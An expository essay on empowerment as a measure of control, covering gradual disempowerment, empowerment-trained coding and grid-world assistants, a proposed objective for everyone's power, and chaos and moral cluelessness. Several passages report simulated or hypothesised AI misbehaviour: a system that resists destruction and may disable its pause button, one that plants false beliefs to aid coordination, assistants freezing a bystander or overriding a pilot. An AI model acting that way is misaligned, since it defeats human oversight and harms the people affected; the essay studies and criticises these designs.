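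User approval does not solve the problem. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received positive ratings more often than average. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but note that the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed.

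### Influence that people hold together

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output and labour receives about 60 per cent. If AI replaces most human work, governments and companies will have less need to keep people prosperous and content, and people will have less money and leverage to object with.

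Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and stop the process by arguing that losses in one area make resistance harder in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, unlike earlier machines that took over narrow tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still needed, much of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would disappear.

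Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how the individual and social effects might connect. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but their output reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. The conversation study has no data on competition at work, so it doesn't test this.

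Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as unable to command resources or meaningfully influence outcomes, which is close to lacking empowerment in the technical sense. They do not measure this in bits, and measuring individuals separately could miss most of a group's loss of influence. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. Together they have 1 bit of empowerment over the result. If the other 100 vote at random, a single voter has less than 0.005 bits. If the government began to ignore the vote, the group would lose its entire bit, but each person's empowerment would hardly change, and the individual losses would add up to only about 0.46 bits. A measurement of this kind of influence would have to treat the whole group as the sender.

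Measured empowerment also depends on which outcomes are counted. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Their measured empowerment might then rise if the calculation covered only what they can buy and do in their own lives, but it would fall if the calculation covered the direction of the economy.

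Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring gradual disempowerment in a deployed system by calculating their lower bound on goal revelation from records of people's interactions. The analyst must divide the records into periods, identify the goal each person was pursuing and judge whether they achieved it. If the system has changed what people want, the records will contain the new goals, and the bound may stay high because people achieve them.

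## What happens when AI assistants are built to raise people's empowerment?

An assistant trained to raise one person's empowerment can help that person without knowing what they want, but it can also take control away from other people nearby. The evidence comes mostly from small simulated worlds and one study of 18 programmers. An objective that protects everyone's power at once exists mainly as theory. It is meant to make assistants' behaviour predictable to people.

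### From Asimov's laws to a training objective

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, the proposal does not rely on language and combines three empowerment heuristics, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Salge and Polani used channel capacity itself, but later researchers replaced it with quantities that an assistant can compute or learn more easily.

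In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues gave an assistant extra reward for the variety of final states a person could reach. They estimated this variety from random simulated runs. It can include changes the person did not cause, so someone blown about by the wind might score highly. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) similarly measured another agent's choices by the states it could reach, without looking at its actions.

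In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues built an assistant that again took into account the link between a person's actions and their outcomes. It maximised the person's effective empowerment, which it learned to estimate with a contrastive method. Effective empowerment depends on what the person currently does, so an assistant could in principle raise it by making someone with settled habits behave less predictably.

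### Writing the predictable part

A largely overlapping group then applied the idea to language models that help people write code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses the familiar problem of suggestions that begin well but continue past a point where the programmer wanted to do something else. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before that point.

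To train the assistant, the method picks a random point in each of many finished programs and treats everything before it as the code written so far. A language model then gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. The negative logarithm of this probability is the token's surprise, in bits. Starting from the random point, the method adds up the surprise and keeps the longest stretch whose total stays below a chosen threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

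Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three tokens carry a total of 0.12 bits of information, and the fourth adds a full bit. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to empowerment through an upper bound. If *A* is the next token the person writes, *s* the text so far and *S′* the later text, then

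$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s) \;\le\; H(A\mid s)$$

A person whose next token is easy to predict therefore has little effective empowerment over the text, and loses little if the assistant writes it. The method can't calculate the entropy *H*(*A*|*s*) exactly, so it assumes that a language model's probabilities are close to the person's own, and replaces the average surprise over all possible tokens with the surprise of the token the person actually wrote. That estimate can be far off in a single case. If people choose one of two tokens 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when they write the common token and 3.3 bits when they write the rare one. Ellis and colleagues call it a rough approximation that works well in practice.

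### Simulated and human programmers

In the simulated tests, Google's Gemma-3-27B model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested code, and Gemma accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. Empower increased Gemma's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with an assistant trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. It also did better on a score that gives less credit for a correct solution the more the programmer had to read and write.

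Gemma, the simulated programmer, had also written the 4,138 programs used to train the assistant. The assistant had thus learned to predict the same model it later helped, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well the method would learn from people's code. Results were similar with a second simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B.

The human study compared Empower with an untrained version of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Eighteen participants worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which.

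| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

If the 18 participants had no preference, the chance of at least 14 choosing Empower would be about 1.5 per cent. The difference in relevance could easily be chance. The difference in acceptance rates is larger than chance would suggest if every suggestion is independent, but they may not be, because about 9,700 suggestions came from only 18 people. Participants deleted fewer characters after accepting Empower's suggestions, but those suggestions were also about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of typical length, people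 deleted about 22 per cent of Empower's text and 16 per cent of the other assistant's.

Participants evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. The study does not show whether they liked it because it stopped at decisions or because its suggestions were shorter and fewer. An assistant with equally short, fixed-length suggestions would have been a better comparison. The experiments measured success and preference, but not whether participants' empowerment rose.

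### Does anyone need to decide the predictable part?

Empower assumes that people do not need to decide predictable text themselves. How well this holds depends on the threshold for predictability. The simulations used a threshold of 0.32 bits, so the model had to give the whole stretch of text a probability of at least 80 per cent. The human study used 4 bits, which allows a probability as low as one in sixteen. A choice between two equally likely continuations adds only one bit, so the assistant could learn to write past three such choices before stopping. Ellis and colleagues picked the 4-bit threshold because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

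Surprise also doesn't measure importance. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict but rarely matters. If the later text includes the token the person typed, as it does in a program, the last term in the formula is zero, so a variable's name can count for as much as the choice of algorithm. Conversely, most people may write "greater than" at a point where this program needs "greater than or equal to". If the assistant suggests "greater than", it makes a decision that the programmer may not notice.

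As long as people can easily reject a suggestion, they can still write something else, just as the user of a feed that predicts "news" keeps full control if switching is easy. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that predict what a person would do and then do it automatically. Acting automatically removes the person's chance to refuse. Someone who almost always clicks "yes" when asked whether to delete old files is highly predictable, but the choice matters a great deal on the one occasion they would have clicked "no".

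### When helping one person disempowers another

Ellis and colleagues consider only one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant doesn't know the bystander's goal.

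The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment beside each trained assistant with its empowerment beside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

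| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. An assistant with more abilities did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximising assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

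In the layouts with the largest losses, an assistant that could only push boxes sometimes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there. An assistant that could also pull them built a narrow passage and blocked it with its body. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

In the last example, leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, it would not count. The rates are also hard to interpret because a reduction of any size counts. If the estimates are noisy, even an assistant with no effect on the bystander would appear to reduce their empowerment about half the time. Noise alone could not explain the 96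 per cent figure, but it could explain most of the others.

The estimate of empowerment is simple, too. It measures how much a single move affects the agent's position three steps later if everyone, including the assistant, otherwise moves at random. It therefore reflects the positions the trained assistant has brought people into, but not what the assistant would do next. Yang and colleagues also prove that bystanders lose empowerment overall when the assistant often takes actions that reduce it and their gains elsewhere are smaller, though these conditions nearly amount to assuming the conclusion.

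As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, where agents had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 per cent of those, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander reached their goal more often, but the user reached theirs less often. Yang and colleagues point out that weighting the two people equally is only one option, and that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take.

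### Removing people as noise

The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and eliminated them. They argue that the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

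This explanation isn't fully convincing, because noise reduces empowerment even when it is expected. In the earlier collision experiment, a simulated agent kept away from its neighbour because it knew the neighbour moved at random. An assistant with an accurate estimate of the user's empowerment could likewise have a reason to freeze anyone who might get in the way. The simple estimate may have missed this benefit, or a frozen bystander may have blocked the user's path. The comparison assistant also froze the bystander at random times, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless. The result therefore doesn't establish that maximising a user's empowerment is safe for others who make that user's life less predictable.

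### An objective for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the problem by including everyone in the objective. Their AI system doesn't learn what people actually want. It calculates each person's individual power *I<sub>h</sub>*, based on how reliably they could attain each of many possible goals, and combines the results:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\kappa I_h(s)}$$

The exponent κ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With κ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. The combined power falls to 0.91 bits if one has 5 bits and the other has 1, and to −0.02 bits if one has 6 and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms similar to those of welfare economics. One axiom requires that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, and another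 requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged.

This makes some losses impossible to offset. With κ = 3, if one person loses their last bit, no gain to seven others who started with one bit each can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may look extreme, and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

A second formula combines *P* over time and over possible futures:

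$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here γ<sub>*r*</sub> sets how much the future counts, a larger η gives more protection against periods of low power, and a larger ρ makes the system more averse to uncertainty. For example, if η = 1, the future is known with certainty, and two moments count equally, then having 2 bits of power at both moments scores 1, while having 4 bits at the first and none at the second scores −0.09.

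The system chooses its actions partly at random, but is more likely to choose those that lead to a higher *L*. Heitzig and Potham recommend this "soft" maximisation because any measure of power will leave something out, and a system that maximised it fully might find actions that only seem empowering.

### Confirmations, commitments and norms

They argue that this objective would lead an AI system to behave helpfully without separate rules, for instance by sometimes asking for confirmation. Suppose a person wants one of two things done but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability to attain either goal is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts over when the answers differ, this rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lose more through delay than it gains in accuracy.

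The system would also make commitments. If a person doesn't know how an assistant will respond to each command, a binding promise gives them usable control without changing what the assistant will do. Learning how the lever was wired had the same effect.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, for one perfectly rational person, a system that always takes the best action does at least as well if it commits in advance to what it would have done anyway. They say that a system maximising channel capacity would have no reason to commit, because capacity doesn't take beliefs into account. That is true if the system maximises objective empowerment, but a system that maximised subjective empowerment would have a reason to commit.

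The proof assumes that the system can bind itself to a promise and that the person understands it. Real plans may be too complicated to explain, so Heitzig and Potham suggest offering a limited number of buttons, each labelled with one policy. The system would group the person's possible goals and find the policy that best serves each group. The proof also assumes full maximisation, whereas the soft version adds randomness to the system's choices to guard against a flawed measure, which may make the system harder to predict.

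The argument about social norms is less formal. If most people expect others to queue or keep to one side of the road, they can plan accordingly, and a system that broke these norms would make their goals harder to attain. Heitzig and Potham therefore hypothesise, but do not prove, that their system would follow norms that generally help people attain goals. Some norms help most people at the expense of a few, and how the system treated those norms would depend on how strongly it protected the least powerful.

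### How the objective could go wrong

Like capacity, individual power still has a problem with control over trivial things, unless the list of goals leaves out things like the switches in the earlier example. In a companion manuscript, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, study a fix for systems that exploit the choice of goals.

A person's individual power can be high even if they have no control. Suppose a train carries a passenger past ten sights in a fixed order, and being at each sight is a possible goal. The passenger will reach every sight whatever they do. With ζ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.99 per stop, their individual power at the first sight is 3.2 bits, slightly more than that of someone who can go straight to any one of eight sights but must then stay there. Yet the passenger's empowerment is zero. A system using individual power as its measure might therefore choose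 a pleasant, varied and completely predetermined life for people. Counting only the first new goal that events satisfy, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in their analysis, reduces the passenger's individual power to about zero.

In 2022, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues proposed a remedy for interfaces that map people's commands to the wrong actions. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the proposed objective rewards a close link between the situation and the person's command, and between the command and its result, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing.

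Heitzig and Potham do not directly discuss removing people as noise, but their formula gives some protection against it. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and freezing one would give the other a third bit. With κ = 1, their combined power would fall from 1 bit to −0.17, so the formula strongly penalizes freezing. This protection depends on the frozen person staying in the calculation. For example, if one person has 3 bits and another has 1, their combined power is 0.68 bits. If the second person dies and is still counted, with no power, the total falls to −0.17, but if designers remove the dead from the calculation, it rises to 3. Heitzig and Potham accept that questions about who counts and about population ethics are likely to arise.

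Making people more predictable to each other may also help the system raise their empowerment. Traffic rules do this openly, but Heitzig and Potham say their system might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs improved coordination. They suggest penalising the system for the gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts.

Shutdown is a more serious difficulty. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their system would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove the power its help gives them. In their example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system allows pausing if it expects to be paused in fewer than about one step in eleven. But their calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the paper's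 definitions require raising 2 to the number of bits. Under those definitions, with exponents of 1, the limit is about one step in a thousand. If the system's help added only 2 bits, the limit would be about one in three. The system therefore has a stronger reason to disable the pause button when people gain more from its help.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases people's power by their measure, so it is not clearly undesirable. The strength of this reply depends on how good the measure is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the earlier version of the proposal, similarly says that its system would "not disempower humans (by definition)". That version included a learning experiment in a grid world, while the 2026 paper leaves experiments to a follow-up and calls for independent attempts to find faults.

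They also propose ways to keep people from depending on the system. Designers could make it assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or start trying to minimise people's power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Designers could also use *L* as a limit instead of a target, so the system would pursue its user's goals, but only through actions that it does not expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run.

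## Does empowerment extend to effects that nobody can foresee?

Empowerment includes distant effects only if different actions still lead to recognisably different results by then. Many actions have large effects that it doesn't include, because countless other small causes shape the same events. Someone who stops a stranger to ask for directions may change which children are born next year, but cannot use the question to choose which ones. When the effects of an action grow over time, the agent may gain a great deal of control over the future or none, depending on what it knows at the start and how much noise grows with the effects.

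### Empowerment from sensitivity

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, calculate empowerment from how strongly later states respond to small actions. Their method, which predates the work on process empowerment, starts from the path that a system would follow if the agent did nothing and there were no noise. It then works out how far a small action at step *r* would move the state at a later step *s* away from that path:

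$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = \nabla f(x_{s-1})\cdots\nabla f(x_{r+1})\; g(x_r)$$

Here *g* describes how the action first changes the state, and each ∇*f* describes how one further step stretches or shrinks that change. Collecting these numbers for every action and every later state of interest gives a sensitivity matrix.

If the actions and the noise are small, the later states respond in proportion to the actions. The channel is then a Gaussian one with several parallel parts, and its capacity is

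$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\; \tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2\!\big(1 + \rho_i^2\,\sigma_i\big)$$

where the noise has a variance of 1, *P* is the total variance of the actions, and each ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is a singular value of the matrix, the factor by which the system stretches actions in one independent direction. The agent divides *P* among the directions as in the earlier collision experiment. (The paper prints ρ<sub>*i*</sub> without the square, but the standard formula needs it if ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is a singular value.)

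Empowerment is connected to Lyapunov exponents, the long-run average rates at which small differences between two states grow or shrink. A positive exponent means that differences grow, the usual sign of chaos in a system that stays within bounds. Ordinary exponents cover differences in any direction, but Tiomkin and colleagues define "control Lyapunov exponents", which cover only the differences that the agent's actions can produce. For a single action and a very distant outcome, these exponents describe how the outcome's sensitivity to the action grows.

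### Balancing pendulums

Tiomkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that starts out hanging down. It is a metre long with a mass of one kilogram, and the agent's motor can apply at most 1 newton-metre of torque. Holding the pendulum horizontal would take 9.8 newton-metres, so the agent cannot lift it directly. At each moment, the agent moves towards higher empowerment, calculated over the next half second.

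The agent swings the pendulum at full torque for about 13 seconds, until it reaches the top, and then keeps it there with very small torques. The agent gets no reward for this. The pendulum ends up at the top because gravity magnifies a small tilt there and opposes one at the bottom. By the pendulum's equations, a brief push at the top changes the angle half a second later by about 2.3 times as much as the same push at the bottom.

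Two related measures led to the same behaviour in about 10 seconds. One was the control Lyapunov exponent, and the other was the effect of a single action on the whole path that follows. With the original measure, the agent also balanced a double pendulum using only a motor at the joint between its two links, and balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart.

In these tests, sensitivity gives the agent more control, but the agent knows the equations and the current state and looks only half a second ahead. Tiomkin and colleagues add that always moving towards higher empowerment leads only to the most sensitive states and is unlikely to be enough to control something as complex as a humanoid robot.

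### One push, many steps later

A system with a single number as its state shows what happens over longer horizons. Let *x* be the distance from the path that the system would otherwise follow, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + a_t + w_t$$

The agent acts only at the first step, and its action *a* has a variance of 1. The sensor that reads the final state adds noise with a variance of 1. The term *w<sub>t</sub>* is noise in the system itself and may be zero. After *n* steps, the action has moved the state by *k*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*a*, so without noise in the system the agent's empowerment is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *k*<sup>2(*n*−1)</sup>).

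| Steps | *k* = 2, no noise in the system (bits) | *k* = 2, unit noise at every step (bits) | *k* = 0.5, no noise in the system (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

With *k* = 2 and no noise in the system, the effect of the action doubles at every step while the sensor's noise stays the same, so empowerment grows by about 1 bit per step. With *k* = 0.5, the effect halves at every step until the sensor can't detect it. The second system is more predictable because it returns to the same path whatever the agent does, which is also why the agent has no lasting control over it.

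The middle column levels off at 0.40 bits because the noise that comes with the action grows as fast as the action's effect. For any *k* above 1, the limit is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(2 − 1/*k*²), which is always below half a bit, and a better sensor wouldn't raise it.

Some growth still preserves more empowerment than none. If *k* = 1 and there is unit noise at every step, empowerment falls towards zero, because each new disturbance is as large as the original action and the disturbances accumulate. If *k* = 2, the early action has had longer to grow than the later disturbances, so they can't mask it completely.

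Other people can cause this kind of noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as interference that passes through the same system before it reaches an agent's future state. A system that magnifies one person's small actions usually magnifies their neighbours' small actions too.

### Influence without control

The linear system lets *x* grow for ever, but most real quantities have limits. The doubling map is a standard example of chaos within limits. A point lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and each step doubles its position and drops any whole number:

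$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1$$

A point at 0.3 moves to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The rule has no randomness, and small differences double at every step, as they did with *k* = 2.

Suppose the agent can shift the point once, by any amount, before the first step. It knows the point's position only to one part in a million, and its sensor can distinguish a million final positions. Right after the shift, the agent has log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, of empowerment over the position. Each step doubles the range of possible positions, which reduces the agent's empowerment by 1 bit. It has 9.9 bits after ten steps and 0.9 after 19. After 20 steps, the range covers the whole interval and only 0.02 bits remain.

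Yet moving the point by an extra ten-millionth at the start still changes its position 20 steps later by about a tenth of the interval. Anyone who later learned the exact starting point could work out from the final position whether the agent had made this extra move. But the agent could not know in advance which final position either choice would lead to.

An agent has influence over an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. It has control to the extent that it can choose an action to bring about the result. In the doubling map, an agent keeps its influence indefinitely but eventually loses control. Objective empowerment, calculated from the exact starting point, is still 19.9 bits after 20 steps, while subjective empowerment is almost zero.

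If the agent measured the starting point a thousand times more precisely, it would keep control for only ten more steps, because the error doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. The agent would do much better if it could look again and make a small correction at every step.

The linear formula doesn't show this loss. For the doubling map, with a known starting point and fixed sensor noise, it would add another bit at every step forever. The formula holds only while the deviations stay small, which limits how far ahead anyone can use it in a chaotic system.

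### Clueless about consequences

Moral philosophers face a related problem. The simplest form of consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, including those in the distant future. In 2000, James Lenman argued that if this view is correct, it is nearly impossible to know whether anyone acts rightly.

*Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course on MIT OpenCourseWare, summarizes Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Actions that affect which people come to exist have massive effects that nobody can trace. Killings and births are obvious examples, but many trivial actions have such effects too. Their foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the whole. If consequentialism is true, we can hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because we cannot know how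 the world would have gone otherwise. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts part of this argument. In her example, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them and, in turn, other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything this child does, and everything that follows from it, then depends partly on the decision to help. Those effects are probably far larger than the benefit of one safe crossing.

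Greaves rejects two reasons for dismissing unforeseeable effects. The first, found in the work of G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, is that effects fade like ripples on a pond. They do not fade, because the number of people whose existence depends on a decision is likely to grow with each generation. The second is that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, the total behaves like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. With 100 effects of equal size, the expected imbalance is about 8 times the size of one effect, and with 10,000 it is about 80 times. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one action will turn out better than another.

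But she argues that we can still decide what to do by choosing the action with the highest expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. For every way that helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. These possibilities cancel out, so the foreseeable benefit of a safe crossing makes helping her the better choice.

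Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. The probability of red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle should be restricted, not abandoned, because people rely on something like it whenever they give a coin of unknown fairness an even chance of landing heads. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly argues that high stakes we cannot see don't undermine ordinary judgements about expected value.

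### How the two problems compare

None of these works discusses empowerment, so any comparison is an inference. The old lady's case closely resembles the doubling map after 20 steps. Whether the passer-by helps her has an enormous effect on who lives in the 22nd century, but the passer-by can't control who that will be. Their subjective empowerment over those distant events is close to zero, because they would make almost the same forecast whether or not they help. Greaves's calculation also leaves these events out of the decision, for much the same reason.

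Expected value and empowerment can still disagree. Suppose one policy leads to an ordinary future for certain, while another leads to a wonderful future or a terrible one with equal probability. If the wonderful future is as far above the ordinary one as the terrible future is below it, the two policies have the same expected value. But the outcome always reveals which policy was chosen, so whoever chooses has 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment depends on how the whole range of likely outcomes differs between policies, not just on the average.

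There is a larger gap in cases of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reason to think that one action's unforeseen effects would be systematically better than another's, some reason to think they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. There is fairly good evidence about how many deaths the nets prevent. But preventing these deaths also affects the size of the population over later generations, and there are serious arguments on each side about whether a larger population would be good or bad. These later effects, good or bad, could be larger than the immediate benefit.

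The principle of indifference does not help because, unlike the stories about the dictator, the arguments are not symmetrical. Empowerment does not help either. A group of donors might have considerable control over child mortality, and even over later population size, without knowing which result to aim for, and empowerment would measure only their control. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's division between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

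Greaves tentatively explores the idea that people in complex cases should keep a set of probability functions, all compatible with the evidence, rather than settle on a single one. If some of these favour giving and others favour not giving, a liberal rule permits both choices, and a restrictive one permits neither. She also takes seriously the sceptical reply that people should simply settle on probabilities and act on them.

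Subjective empowerment would then be a range too. Suppose the evidence about the earlier lever with unknown wiring supports any probability from 10 to 90 per cent that pushing it up turns the lamp on. The agent's subjective empowerment before the first push is then anywhere from 0 to 0.53 bits. Reporting only one figure would hide how little the agent knows about its own control.

### Stopping the clock earlier

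An obvious response is to measure empowerment over a shorter horizon. This is easier to defend for empowerment than for ethics. If effects matter morally, ignoring those after a certain date seems arbitrary. But in the doubling map, almost no control remains after 20 steps, so a measurement that stops there leaves out very little.

The MIT OpenCourseWare handout considers a similar limit on consequences. We often say that somebody else's voluntary decision breaks the chain of causes. Counting only the effects before such a break as consequences would exclude most of the distant effects in Lenman's argument. The handout suggests that this limit is not in the spirit of consequentialism, because the reasons to relieve a famine do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

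A fixed horizon can also miss control that takes effect after a delay. Someone who can leave a house to any of four heirs has 2 bits of empowerment over who will own it after their death. If they die in 30 years, a calculation that covers only the next ten would count none of this control, even though the will's effect is reliable. Calculating empowerment at several horizons would reveal this control and show where other kinds disappear.

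### Looking at broader outcomes

Some broad features of the future are predictable even when the details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but the Earth's orbit will hardly have changed. One could therefore restrict the measure of empowerment to these predictable features.

A predictable feature need not be controllable. In the doubling map, the point's average position over thousands of steps is almost certain to be close to one half whatever the agent does, so the agent has practically no empowerment over it. Recording only whether the point ends in the left or right half does not help, because merging outcomes can never increase the information they carry about an action. After about 20 steps, the agent still loses control of which half the point ends in.

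Defining outcomes more broadly helps when the system preserves a difference that the agent can make. Suppose somebody can release smoke into either of two sealed boxes. Nobody can predict where a particular particle will be a few minutes later, but it will still be in the chosen box. As long as the boxes stay sealed, the person has 1 bit of empowerment over which box contains the smoke.

Repeated actions can also have predictable results when single ones do not. Suppose a decision raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 51 per cent. The empowerment from one such decision is about 0.00007 bits. Someone who sets a rule for 10,000 independent decisions can raise the expected number of good results from 5,000 to 5,100, while chance typically moves the total by about 50. That person has about half a bit of empowerment over the total.

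*Clues for Consequentialists* makes a related statistical argument against Lenman. It argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives us good reason to follow strategies based on them even though we don't know most of their distant effects. This is a good answer to cases like that of the old lady, but it is less convincing for the bednets, where the later effects may also follow a pattern and the disagreement is partly about whether that pattern is good. A charity could report its control over child deaths accurately and still leave out the effects that matter most, because predictable outcomes are not necessarily the important ones.

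### Keeping options for later

An agent that can't control the distant future now may still be able to keep the means to control it later. In the doubling map, an agent that uses its one shift at the start has no control over the point's position at step 35. If it saves the shift until step 30 and then measures the point again to one part in a million, it has 14.9 bits of control over that position. The agent only needs to be confident that it will still be able to measure and shift the point at step 30, and doesn't need to predict where the point will be then.

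Some supporters of empowerment as an objective for AI systems argue more broadly that people with very different goals would benefit from many of the same things in the long run, such as health, knowledge and wealth. The further ahead a person plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble each other, at least at first. People's values may also change in unpredictable ways, so any detailed model of what they want will become less accurate. These supporters therefore see the long horizon as the main reason to use empowerment, even though it makes prediction difficult. On their view, an AI system could serve people's long-term interests by increasing their empowerment, while knowing little about what those interests are.

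This argument is partly right. In a long strategy game, the exact position of a piece may soon stop mattering, while the resources a player has saved continue to determine what the player can do. But the argument assumes that someone can predict which resources will remain useful. Savings can lose their value and skills can become obsolete. An estimate of someone's options in 50 years is itself a forecast, even if it is less detailed than a prediction of what they will do with those options.

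Critics also point out that people keep options in order to use them, and using an option often means giving up others. The agent in the doubling map gains nothing by saving its shift if it never shifts the point. An assistant that always favoured future options might oppose an expensive holiday or refuse a dying patient's request for euthanasia. In the 2020 experiments by Yuqing Du and colleagues, an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

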